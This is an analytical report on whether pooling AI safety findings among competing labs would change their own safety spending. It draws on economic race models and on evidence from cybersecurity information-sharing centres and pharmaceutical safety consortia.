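Labs also race each other to build more capable models. Safety work and capability work use the same researchers and chips, so more of one leaves less for the other. If a rival's findings save a lab six months of safety work, the lab can use those months to make its models safer or to get ahead. In Gordon and colleagues' model, a firm that needed less security of its own kept the money it saved. A racing lab may instead use the saved time to build a more powerful model sooner, and that model may bring new dangers.

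### When safer technology invites more risk

Economists use the term risk compensation when people respond to a safety improvement by taking more risk. For example, a driver with better brakes may go faster. Risk compensation differs from free-riding because a lab would respond the same way to its own discovery. It also differs from moral hazard, in which people take more risk because someone else will bear the loss.

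Suppose a lab can release its next model carefully or quickly. For a careful release, the lab assigns 30 people to safety testing and has a 40% chance of beating its rival to a prize worth $100 million, with a 2% chance of a disaster that would destroy the prize. For a fast release, it assigns only 10 people to testing, and the chance of winning rises to 60% and the chance of disaster to 40%. The careful release is worth $39.2 million on average and the fast one $36 million, so the lab chooses the careful release.

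Then a rival shares a safeguard that cuts the fast release's chance of disaster to 30% and barely changes the careful release's. The fast release is now worth $42 million. The lab moves 20 people from testing to capability research, and the chance of disaster rises from 2% to 30%. If the safeguard had cut the fast release's risk to 1%, the lab would still have moved the 20 people, but everyone would have been safer than before.

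*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states racing to deploy a risky technology. In this draft model, too, making the technology safer can raise the overall chance of disaster, but past a certain level of safety, further improvements always lower it. Safety improvements are more likely to raise the risk when the rivalry is mild, because bitter rivals may already be using the riskiest version.

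Risk compensation is more gradual in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Three labs each put half of their computing power into capability research and 5% into safety research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. The table shows what happens if each month of safety research produces more knowledge, which is one way to represent a successful pool.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk if labs kept their old pace | Share of computing power for capability research after labs respond | Risk after labs respond |
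|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 78% | 59% |
| Twice | 32% | 95% | 44% |

The labs race faster when they share safety knowledge, which cancels between a quarter and a third of the safety gain. Their own safety investment can't fall as a share here because Gan fixes it at 5%, so they divert the extra computing power from serving customers. If labs could also divert it from safety research, they might lose more of the gain.

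Real people may respond less to the level of risk than these models assume. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed 338 participants who raced in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and paid more immediately, but raised the chance of a setback at the end. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

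Players were no more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%. They chose the unsafe option more often after their rival had done so, and when they were falling behind. The researchers found these last two patterns in exploratory analyses, after they had found nothing in their planned tests. Setbacks also hurt only the player who took the risk. Still, the results suggest that a pool's effect on who is ahead could matter as much as its effect on how dangerous the technology is.

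### Knowing how far ahead a rival is

A lab can decide separately whether to share a safety method and whether to reveal how capable its next model will be. Several well-known race models deal only with what labs know about each other's capabilities.

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is $c-s$, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability $1-s$. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is the enmity between them.

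When every team knows every capability, the winner's safety is

$$s=\frac{\Delta}{e},$$

up to a maximum of 1, where $\Delta$ is the gap in capability between the top two teams. If enmity is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. If it is ahead by only 0.1, it chooses 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

The next table applies the paper's formulas to two teams. A higher $\mu$ means capability matters more and a team gains relatively little by cutting corners.

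| | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mu=2$, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| $\mu=0.5$, enmity 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The race is safest when teams don't know even their own capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks if it is weak, so the winner is likely to have taken big risks only if both teams are weak. When both capabilities are public, two strong teams will also cut corners if they are similar in capability.

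*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so the team with the lower score sometimes wins. Public information is then more dangerous than private information only when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. In one of the paper's examples, this happens when a lead of 0.1 gives more than about a 65% chance of winning. When the chance is lower, openness makes the race safer, because rivals that find they are far apart compete less. In the paper's example of the American missile programme, the US Air Force believed in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the country rushed to catch up. By 1961 the United States had 40 long-range missiles and learned that the Soviets had four.

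Neither model directly covers labs pooling safety findings, but we can adapt Armstrong and colleagues' formulas. Suppose shared findings reduce the score a team gives up for each unit of safety from 1 to $k$, so that its score is $c-ks$. The winner's safety rises to $\Delta/(ke)$, while the total score it gives up for safety, $ks$, stays at $\Delta/e$. With a lead $\Delta$ of 0.1 and enmity $e$ of 0.5, reducing $k$ from 1 to 0.5 doubles the winner's safety from 0.2 to 0.4, and it gives up 0.2 of its score in both cases.

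In this model, pooling makes the race safer without changing each team's own safety investment. This also holds when teams know only their own capabilities or no team's. Investment stays the same because a 10% increase in safety effort always raises the chance of avoiding disaster by 10%, however little effort a given level of safety takes. Once a team reaches full safety, it puts any further effort it saves into speed. Labs would start shifting effort to speed earlier if shared findings left little for more safety work to achieve.

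Emery-Xu and colleagues also look at races in which the loser's safety matters, for example because both sides run dangerous tests along the way. Each side then puts less effort into safety, because part of that effort helps only if its rival wins, an outcome it hardly values. If both sides' efforts count equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither side knows its own or its rival's capability, safety effort falls by 45% unless it was already at its maximum.

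A pool resembles this version of the model in that a lab's findings make a rival's victory safer too. But a pool also gives each lab knowledge it didn't have before, whereas this version only averages the two sides' efforts.

### How many labs are racing

The number of labs also affects how they divide their resources between speed and safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it arrives.

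When there are more than a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the same critical number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because each firm can do more safety work while also moving faster. If the staff time saved by pooling safety knowledge works like extra resources, pooling could lower the risk when there are few labs and raise it when there are many.

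In Gan's baseline, two racing labs would each put 11% of their computing power into capability research, three would each put in 50%, and four would each put in 95%, the most the model allows. A pool that helped new labs enter the race could therefore speed it up, even if it shared only safety findings.

### Slowing down together

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several rival companies soon expressed support. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention.

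In their model, each firm can choose any speed from 0 to 1 and change it at any time. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed $g$ between 0 and 1. A disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen only while at least one firm is above the threshold. Racing means always going at full speed. Two firms that are level with each other and with the threshold can instead pace themselves by advancing at speed $g$.

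A firm's profits grow at a rate $\alpha$ with its own capability and shrink at a rate $\beta$ with its rival's. In the simplest case, the danger is the same however far the firms go above the threshold. Pacing is then possible if the disaster rate is at least $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, and racing remains an equilibrium unless the disaster rate is above $(1-g)\alpha$. The table shows the results for $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ and a disaster rate of 0.3.

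| Speed of safety progress | Pacing possible from | Racing possible up to | Result at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Racing only |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Either |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Pacing only |

Faster safety progress makes restraint easier because a firm gains less by racing. At a safety speed of 0.9, a firm that races moves only slightly faster than one that paces itself, but it still risks disaster. When the firms could end up either racing or pacing themselves, both may prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone.

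But faster safety progress doesn't always remove the racing equilibrium. If the danger grows with the firms' distance above the threshold, faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous, because the firms pull away from the threshold more slowly. Fudenberg and Koh show that racing can then survive even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. With the same profits and a discount rate of 3, racing survives at every speed of safety progress if each unit of distance adds less than 4 to the disaster rate.

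A pool that sped up safety research could therefore help labs slow down, but it wouldn't guarantee it. Firms in this model spend nothing on safety, and safety progress comes from outside at a fixed speed, so the model can't show whether labs would cut their own safety budgets if a pool sped up that progress.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder when firms can see only the AI models their rivals have released, because a firm could race in secret and build a lead before its rival noticed. Revealing capabilities therefore helps firms hold back, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model it can make the race more dangerous. In that model, teams choose a level of safety once, but Fudenberg and Koh's firms can keep responding to what they see, so a firm that starts racing can expect its rival to do the same.

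Gan's model gives an idea of how much time restraint could buy. The rate of catastrophe at any moment is

$$\lambda=(h+k\dot F)\,e^{-S}.$$

Here $h$ is the danger of having models of a given capability in use, $k\dot F$ is the danger from pushing capability forward, and $S$ is the stock of safety knowledge. A year of safety research adds about 1.03 to $S$, which cuts the danger at every later level of capability by almost two thirds. A lab that slows down therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each level, but it is exposed to the danger at that level for longer.

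A catastrophe would ruin all three labs, but each considers only its own loss, so it counts only a third of the danger its speed adds to the industry. Each also wants the commercial prize for arriving early. Because of these two incentives, racing labs accept a month's delay only if it removes 33 times as much danger as they would require under a common rule that set one pace for all of them.

The race starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing labs take 18 months to get there, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule they take 69 months, and the chance falls to 6%. If only one lab slows to that pace, its rivals cut capability research from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the chance falls only to 57%.

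Gan took the 18 months and the 75% as assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so only the comparison is a result. When Gan assumes a 25% risk for the racing labs, the common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main case.

Safety research always gets 5% of computing power, so the common rule makes AI safer by giving labs more time. They do nearly four times as many months of safety research before the most powerful systems arrive. An agreement about speed can therefore increase the total amount of safety work without changing its share of computing power.

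Gan also finds that complete openness about capability findings would slow labs to the same pace as the common rule. If every lab published these findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each lab's research would push all of them into danger together. This result doesn't support pooling only safety findings, because labs that did so could still get ahead of one another and would still have a reason to race. In practice, openness would also slow labs less than it does in the model, because they would publish late and keep some of their research private.

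### What happens to the safety budget

None of these models shows whether a lab that receives its rivals' safety findings would spend more or less on its own safety work. In the models by Armstrong and colleagues, Emery-Xu and colleagues, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, labs choose between safety and speed but have no safety findings to exchange. In the models by Gan and by Fudenberg and Koh, safety knowledge improves over time, but labs don't choose how much to spend on improving it.

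Answering the question would require a model that includes the cross effect and lets labs choose their safety research, their speed and what they share. In the adapted version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, making safety easier to achieve left labs' own safety investment unchanged, but only because of how the model relates effort to risk.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) comes closer to this report's question by studying the price of computing power, which both safety and capability work need. When labs are alike, a higher price makes them safer if and only if capability gains more than safety from extra scale. Cheaper computing power therefore makes labs less safe in that case, but can make them safer when safety gains more from scale.

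A pool that spares labs from running the same tests has a similar effect to cheaper computing power. If doubling computing power improved capability by 60% but safety by only 20%, a lab would have more reason to put the savings into capability. If the percentages were reversed, the same savings could make the lab safer. Findings that make only safety work easier differ because they also change how much safety a lab gets from each hour of that work.

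Jensen and colleagues also find that a large enough subsidy to a single lab can make the chance of disaster arbitrarily small. Smaller subsidies usually make the race safer if the lab is much more safety-conscious than its competitors, but often make it less safe if the lab is only somewhat more safety-conscious. A pool can have the same problem if its most careful member is best able to use what others share, since that member may use part of the benefit to go faster.

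### Safety findings that also raise capability

Some findings, such as human-feedback training, improve both safety and capability. Stafford and colleagues model this by giving each state a single stock of technical knowledge, which it can use to deploy either a more powerful version of the technology or a safer one.

Sharing such a finding can make a race closer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the chance of disaster was 40% when the leader was ahead by 0.3. If that leader shares a finding that adds 0.2 to its rival's capability, its lead shrinks to 0.1 and the chance of disaster doubles to 80%. The leader now invests less in safety, even though it shared the finding to make AI safer. Sharing a less useful finding that didn't help the rival catch up might have been better.

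A lab that expects this will keep the finding to itself unless it gets something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a draft paper about competition between states, considers a bargain in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the follower agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. Stafford and Trager compare it to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and receive help with civilian nuclear power.

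Sharing discoveries can persuade a follower not to race where cash payments fail. A follower that takes money instead of knowledge falls further behind until it can no longer threaten to race, and the leader then has no reason to keep paying. Shared discoveries keep the follower close enough to resume the race if the leader stops sharing. But when winning is very valuable, this bargain works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large.

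Stafford and Trager don't model spending on safety, though they expect a lab with fewer active rivals would be under less pressure to cut it. Their bargain also requires the follower to promise to give something up, which ordinary pooling doesn't. Without such a promise, labs can share a deception detector more safely than a better training method, because the detector probably does less to help a rival catch up.

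## Evidence from cybersecurity sharing centres

Companies have pooled knowledge about cyberattacks for more than 25 years, long enough to test whether this changes their own security spending. Soon after the first information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) opened, Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn asked in *An Economics Perspective on the Sharing of Information Related to Security Breaches* whether the centres would promote innovation or encourage members to underinvest and rely on one another. They suggested using the centres to test this, but nobody seems to have published such a test. Most of the evidence covers who contributes information, and only a little covers what organisations do about their own security after they start sharing.

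### How a report becomes an alert

In 1998, a presidential directive encouraged American industries that run critical infrastructure, such as banking and electricity, to set up information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs). The financial industry's centre, FS-ISAC, opened the next year. It has about 5,000 member firms that together hold $100 trillion in assets, according to FS-ISAC's *What we do*.

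Suppose a bank finds new malware in an email to its staff. It can send FS-ISAC a description of the attack, including technical signs such as the sender's address. FS-ISAC's *The Global FinCyber Utility* explains that the centre's analysts study members' reports alongside other sources and send alerts to members. Members can feed these alerts directly into their security software, which checks their systems for the same signs.

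Members also get regular briefings, joint exercises and help during an attack, and heads of security at the larger firms meet every month. In 2015, a basic service was free and the most expensive membership cost $49,950 a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing*. In New York State, 60% of large banking organisations belonged, but only 25% of small ones. Fees now depend on measures of a firm's size, such as assets and revenue.

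A security alert helps a firm only if the firm can act on it. In 2013, criminals stole the card details of more than 40 million customers from the retailer Target. The company had installed software that could delete malware automatically, but its security team had reportedly turned that function off. The next year, when the Target attack was already widely known, criminals broke into another retailer, Home Depot, in a similar way. They appeared to use a new version of the malware found at Target, according to *Network Effects and Data Breaches* (Maasberg and Liu, 2015).

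### A few members supply most of the information

ISACs generally have no way to stop a member from taking information without giving any. The food industry's centre closed because its members shared too little.

A similar service in Luxembourg shows how uneven contributions can be. The country's computer emergency centre runs a platform where organisations post descriptions of threats. Gillard, Percia David and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Collective Action for Tackling Time-Critical Cybersecurity Threats*, found that 1,423 of the platform's 1,908 member organisations, about 75%, had never shared a threat with the whole community. Ten organisations had supplied two thirds of the 39,639 threats.

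Some of the silent members may share within private groups, which the researchers couldn't observe. The number of contributions is also a poor measure of how hard a member works. One organisation with two registered users supplied 14% of the threats, while another with 56 users supplied less than 3%. The platform seems useful even though most members contribute nothing. Gillard and colleagues found that members finished describing a threat sooner when more organisations were taking part, although other changes over the same years could explain some of this correlation.

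The US government runs its own free service, Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), which passes technical signs of attacks, called indicators, between companies and government agencies. The table's figures come from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a review by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general (DHS OIG). The indicators include defensive measures, a smaller category of shared information.

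| Year | Participants | Indicators shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 |

In a 2024 report, the inspector general criticised the fact that participation had dropped by more than half, and the number of indicators by 93%, between 2020 and 2022. According to The Record, the inspector general attributed this partly to the agency in charge, which had no strategy for recruiting and keeping organisations that supply data, and partly to an important federal agency that had stopped sharing because of security concerns.

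That agency had been supplying about 9 million indicators. The total volume fell by less than a fifth when half of all participants left in 2021, but by more than 90% when this agency stopped sharing in 2022. The recovery in 2024 depended just as heavily on one participant, a cybersecurity platform that passes on data from its own customers. It joined in March and supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants.

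These totals don't show how useful the information was. *Beyond Free Riding* (2017) points out that people usually judge free-riding by the volume a member contributes, which ignores quality. A bank that submits one early warning about a new attack may help the others more than a bank that submits thousands of addresses they already block. Earlier reviews by the same inspector general, DHS OIG (2020) and DHS OIG (2022), found that AIS was growing but had made limited progress on quality. For the 2025 review, the inspectors approached 135 participants, but only 10 gave their views, and those 10 found the service useful.

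### Insurance as a reward for sharing

*Rethinking FS-ISAC* (Liu, Zafar and Au, 2013) uses a model of two financial firms to explain why members might withhold information about breaches. A bank that reports a breach can lose customers' trust, while much of the benefit goes to other banks. Whether it reports depends partly on how the centre charges for membership.

In the model, if membership is free, the bank that gains most from sharing relative to its cost may supply all the information while the other supplies none. One bank may also supply everything if the fee depends on a bank's assets, but it may not be the one with the most to gain, because larger banks then also receive more information.

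Charging banks for the amount of information they want can be worse. Suppose the price of full access rises in proportion to the amount of information in the pool. If the pool doubles, the price doubles too, so a bank paying the same fee gets the same amount of information as before. Neither bank gains by contributing, so neither contributes.

Liu and colleagues propose replacing the fee with an insurance premium. Each member would pay the average expected loss across all members, and the centre would use the money to compensate members that suffer breaches. A bank that shares useful information would lower everyone's losses and therefore its own premium. Large banks would pay extra to support small ones, which might otherwise do better outside the scheme.

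In the model, this ends free-riding on information but gives each bank much less reason to protect itself. Suppose a security system costs $1 million and would prevent $3 million of expected losses at one bank. Without insurance, the bank buys it. In a ten-member pool, the insurance covers the bank's losses and the system lowers its premium by only $300,000, so the bank doesn't buy it. The paper's equations imply that each of ten members stops spending on security technology once another dollar would prevent less than $10 of losses.

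In the model, insurance increases sharing mainly because this fall in protection leaves banks with more losses for the information to prevent. Insurance otherwise adds little incentive to share, because Liu and colleagues assume that a report helps the bank that submits it as much as any other. They assume this because the centre combines each report with others. Suppose a report saves each of ten equal-sized banks $50,000. Without insurance, the reporting bank gains $50,000. With insurance, total losses fall by $500,000 and the bank's premium falls by a tenth of that, also $50,000. In practice, a bank probably learns little from its own report, so insurance may encourage sharing more than the model implies.

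Liu and colleagues also simulated 100 firms over ten years. In the first few months, insured firms sometimes lost more than uninsured ones, because they had cut their spending on security technology to pay the premiums. Their losses then fell as shared information accumulated. The simulation assumes that each reported breach makes later ones less likely, so this fall isn't evidence that sharing works.

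A mutual insurer for AI labs would have the same problem if it charged every lab the same premium. It could avoid this by charging less to labs that did more of their own safety work, much as nuclear operators' premiums depend on their inspection results.

### Whether members spend more or less

Liu and colleagues' model can't show how sharing changes a bank's total security budget, because it holds that budget fixed. They do this because most organisations set their budgets before the financial year begins. But the model's formula suggests what might happen if budgets could change. A bank's chance of repelling an attack rises with

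$$z = \frac{t(1+r)}{A},$$

where $t$ is its spending on security technology, $r$ is the information it receives and $A$ is its total assets. A bank with no technology gets nothing from the information. An alert about a virus, for example, can't protect a bank that has no software to block it.

Information therefore makes each dollar of technology more effective, but it also leaves fewer losses to prevent. Suppose the chance of repelling an attack is $1-e^{-z}$, and shared information doubles $z$. The return on the bank's next dollar rises if the bank would otherwise have repelled fewer than half of all attacks, and falls if it would have repelled more. Joining would give poorly defended members a reason to spend more and well-defended members a reason to spend less, and average spending across all members could hide both changes.

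Sharing could also help members judge which security products to buy. The Congressional Research Service compares these products to used cars, because buyers can't easily tell good ones from bad. A bank that hasn't suffered a breach may have good software, or it may have faced few attacks.

The bank may buy a product sooner if other ISAC members report that it worked well, as in Gordon, Loeb, Lucyshyn and Zhou's 2015 example of the security consultants. Researchers would need to know when members adopted each security measure to detect this effect, because total spending over several years might not change.

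No published study seems to compare ISAC members' security spending with non-members' spending, or with their own before they joined. In a 2015 paper on American retail, Maasberg and Liu predicted that the industry would suffer fewer breaches as its ISAC gained members and issued more alerts, but the paper describes research in progress and gives no results.

Even with good data, such comparisons would be difficult. The retail ISAC opened in May 2014, five months after the Target breach became public. A retailer frightened by that breach might have joined the ISAC and doubled its security budget in the same year. In a before-and-after comparison, the increase would look like an effect of joining, even though the breach had caused it. Greater danger can also increase sharing, as The Asian Banker reported in *Supply Chain and Ransomware Threats Drove 60% Increase in Global Cyber Intelligence*.

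Comparing members with non-members has a similar problem, because large banks are more likely to belong to FS-ISAC and would probably have bigger security teams even without it. Counting breaches can mislead too. Outsiders discover about 75% of data breaches, according to one estimate cited by the Congressional Research Service, so better sharing could increase the number of known breaches while making firms safer.

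Better data on firms' own efforts are available from a commercial database of the security products that companies have installed. *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare firms that suffered ransomware attacks with similar firms that didn't, over several years. Researchers could use the same method to compare firms that joined an ISAC with similar ones that didn't, although a list of products wouldn't show how many security staff a firm employed.

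A study of hospitals comes closest to measuring how sharing affects an organisation's own security effort. Temple University's *Does Sharing Make My Data More Insecure?* describes how Sunil Wattal and colleagues followed more than 3,000 American hospitals from 2010 to 2015. Some joined health information exchanges, which let hospitals send patients' records to one another. Joining reduced the likelihood of a data breach by 35% and led hospitals to adopt more security software.

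The researchers compared changes at hospitals that joined with changes at similar hospitals that didn't, and used a further statistical method to separate the effect of joining from the reasons for joining. This is much stronger evidence than simply comparing members with non-members. It shows that organisations can put more into their own security after they start sharing.

But these hospitals were sharing patient records, so the extra security didn't come from learning about one another's defences. A hospital that connects its records to others has more to protect, and its partners have a reason to demand better security. The fall in breaches was larger in states with security laws for the exchanges, which suggests the laws were part of the reason. AI labs that only exchanged research papers would have no similar reason to increase their own safety work. Labs that gave one another access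 to models or confidential test data might have one, because one lab's poor security could then expose the others.

### Legal protection and its limits

Companies had long said they might share more if they weren't worried about breaking privacy or antitrust law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was meant to ease those worries. It created a voluntary system for companies and the government to exchange threat information. The Senate bill protected companies from lawsuits over sharing, except in cases such as gross negligence, and generally let competitors exchange threat information without violating antitrust law.

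Legal protection was evidently not enough to keep people sharing, since AIS collapsed between 2020 and 2022 while the Act was in force. The Congressional Research Service had pointed out that, apart from the antitrust provisions, the bills before Congress did not address the competitive reasons for keeping information secret.

The Senate bill also barred the government from withholding information from companies that shared none in return. This protected companies from pressure to hand over data, but it ruled out an obvious remedy for free-riding. The Congressional Research Service notes that private groups can still exclude members that take information without contributing any, but a government service open to every AI lab might not be able to.

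The Act's main provisions were due to expire on 30 September 2025. Shortly before then, the agency that runs AIS told the inspector general that it had no immediate plans to close the service if the provisions lapsed. It expected a lapse to reduce information sharing, and planned to assess by June 2026 whether AIS was worth its cost of about $1 million a month. Treasury OIG's *Audit of the Department of the Treasury’s Cybersecurity Information Sharing* (2026) appeared after the expiry date but covers only 2023 and 2024, so it can't show whether sharing fell.

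The government still knows much more about how much information is shared than about what the sharing achieves. Its auditor, the Government Accountability Office, has recommended performance measures based on outcomes, according to *GAO Calls for Better Info-Sharing by ONCD and CISA After Cyberattacks*. If AI labs set up a pool, they could record the staff, money and computing power they each devote to safety before it starts. Without those figures, later researchers may know as little about the pool's effect on the labs' own safety investment as they now know about FS-ISAC's effect on its members' security investment.

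### Threat reports and safety research

A bank learns about an attack because criminals targeted it, and it would investigate even if it never shared what it found. Reporting the findings takes some staff time and may cause some embarrassment. A lab, by contrast, has to fund safety research before it has anything to share. A bank that submits nothing to an ISAC may therefore still spend heavily on its own defences, while a lab with no research to contribute may have done very little safety work. The figures from Luxembourg and AIS show that many organisations don't share, but not that they fail to invest.

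Threat reports also go out of date when attackers change their methods. Maasberg and Liu expected better sharing to lead criminals to release new hacking tools more often. A bank that receives good alerts still has to watch for attacks nobody has reported yet, so alerts can replace only part of its work. A method for detecting deception could stay useful longer and replace more of another lab's own research. In that respect, free-riding could be a bigger danger in AI safety research than in an ISAC.

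Reports of jailbreaks are much closer than interpretability research to what ISACs handle, because a lab may discover jailbreaks while protecting its own model and users keep inventing new ones. ISACs' experience is therefore a better guide to sharing jailbreaks than to sharing interpretability research.

An AI safety pool would also have far fewer members. With three or six labs, the others would soon notice if one never contributed, and they could stop sharing with it. But losing one strong research team could hurt the pool even more than losing one large contributor hurt AIS. A new data provider restored most of AIS's volume within a year, whereas a pool of labs might have nobody able to take over the missing research.

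## Evidence from drug-safety and other pharmaceutical consortia

Drug companies' consortia resemble AI safety research more than ISACs do, because their members pay for experiments before they have anything to share. Organ damage ends the development of at least a third of drug candidates, according to a 2010 press release from Nature Biotechnology, so firms have a strong commercial reason to detect it early. There seems to be no published study of what consortium members spent on safety before and after joining, but researchers have measured how drug firms change their own projects when they learn, or expect to learn, from rivals.

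### Why rivals share toxicity results

Companies test new drugs on animals before giving them to people. *The eTOX Data-Sharing Project to Advance in Silico Drug-Induced Toxicity Prediction* explains that companies never publish most of these studies, and that some are hard to find even inside the company that ran them. A company working on a new compound would like to know whether a similar one was toxic in another company's animal tests, but it can only search its own archives.

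Firms also need one another to get new safety tests accepted. A company may have a better test for kidney damage than the standard one, but it gains little if regulators don't trust the results. In *Predictive Safety Testing Consortium*, the non-profit that runs the consortium, the Critical Path Institute (C-Path), describes how companies' methods differed and lacked independent checks, which left regulators unsure which to prefer.

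Suppose a test costs \$5 million to develop and would be worth \$20 million to a firm if regulators accepted it. With only its own data, the firm has a 10% chance of acceptance, so the test is worth \$2 million on average and the firm doesn't develop it. If having rivals check the test in their own laboratories raises the chance to 60%, the test is worth \$12 million on average and the firm develops it. Pooling then raises the firm's own safety investment because the rivals' work makes its own more valuable.

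### From in-house tests to accepted ones

The Predictive Safety Testing Consortium began with five large American drug companies and had 16 members by 2008. A member shows the others a test it has developed in-house, and they try it and add their own data. C-Path collects and summarises the results as a neutral party, and the consortium submits them to regulators in the United States, Europe and Japan. Members can patent tests that come from the collaboration but must give the other members access, according to Pink Sheet's *Critical Path Consortium To Allow Patents But Preserve Access For Partners*.

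The consortium's first success was a set of new tests for kidney damage. For decades, regulators had required two blood tests that often detect damage only once it is considerable. Researchers at Merck and Novartis identified seven proteins in urine that could provide more information, tested them, and passed their findings to the other members for further study. In 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its European counterpart agreed to consider the new tests in rat studies. Technology Networks' *FDA, European Medicines Agency to Consider Additional Test Results* describes this as the first time a group of drug companies had jointly proposed new safety tests and had them accepted.

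Firms still had to run the old blood tests, so any that adopted the new, voluntary tests did more testing than before. They also had to send the FDA whatever they found, which may have discouraged some firms. Many seem to have adopted such tests anyway. *ILSI Health and Environmental Sciences Institute (HESI)*, an account of another consortium, reports that the urine markers the consortium helped get accepted in 2010 are now routine throughout the industry. However, this is the consortium's description of its own success, and it gives no figures for how many tests firms run.

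Progress since then has been slow. In 2018, the FDA accepted a panel of six urine markers for early trials in healthy volunteers, ten years after the decision on rats. Researchers can use the panel to compare groups of volunteers on different doses, but not to monitor one person. In November 2025, the FDA accepted a blood test for GLDH, an enzyme that comes mainly from the liver. The standard liver tests measure enzymes that muscles also contain, so they can give a false alarm in people with muscle disease. The FDA had received the full application almost two years earlier, according to its *Drug Development Tool Qualification Determination* (2025).

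Members have contributed more than 90 laboratory and animal studies and more than ten human studies to these efforts. Firms have therefore put real work into the consortium, but these counts don't show whether they diverted that effort from other safety research. The discovery of the kidney markers fits Varian's best-shot pattern, in which one or two members do the research and the rest benefit. But the other members' data helped persuade regulators, so Merck and Novartis had a reason to welcome their participation.

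AI labs couldn't copy this timetable, because they release new models so often that a test might be obsolete long before a regulator finished a ten-year review of it.

### Sharing old studies without giving away secrets

The eTOX project, which began in 2010, set out to recover studies from the paper and PDF archives of 13 drug companies. By 2014, it had put more than 4,000 of them into one database. Researchers could look up compounds similar to a new one, or train models to predict from a compound's structure whether it would be toxic to animals.

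*Value of shared preclinical safety studies* describes how the project protected confidential data. Lhasa Limited, a British charity, hosted the database as an "honest broker". Everyone in the project could see the studies that companies classed as non-confidential. Only Lhasa and the company that owned a confidential study could see it, and anyone who wanted to build a model from it had to sign a secrecy agreement with that company.

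A successor project, eTRANSAFE, aimed to link results in animals more closely to effects in people. Its members shared more than 10,000 studies, according to *A Simple Framework for Collaborative Development of Predictive Models*. In a survey of those members by Lhasa Limited (2022), companies largely agreed to decide what to release by checking whether the data were already public, whether they still had strategic value, and whether sharing them would cause legal or patent problems. A company could reclassify a study once it became less sensitive.

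These checks favour data that companies no longer need. Even so, *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, a 2026 review, notes that companies are often unwilling to share data on failed compounds. An AI pool with similar rules might receive many findings about retired models and few about current ones.

The companies had paid for the eTOX studies years before sharing them, so sharing could reduce only their later spending. Suppose a company would otherwise test ten compounds on rats for \$1 million each, and a shared model correctly identifies four as toxic. The company drops those four and spends \$6 million instead of \$10 million. Its own safety investment falls by 40%, but it still tests every compound that might reach people.

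### Training a model together

Ten drug companies trained a shared model in a project called MELLODDY without handing over their data. They used federated learning, in which each company trains the model on its own computers and sends out only the changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. The companies kept their compounds' structures secret, and *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* explains that they couldn't even reveal which of their compounds resembled a rival's.

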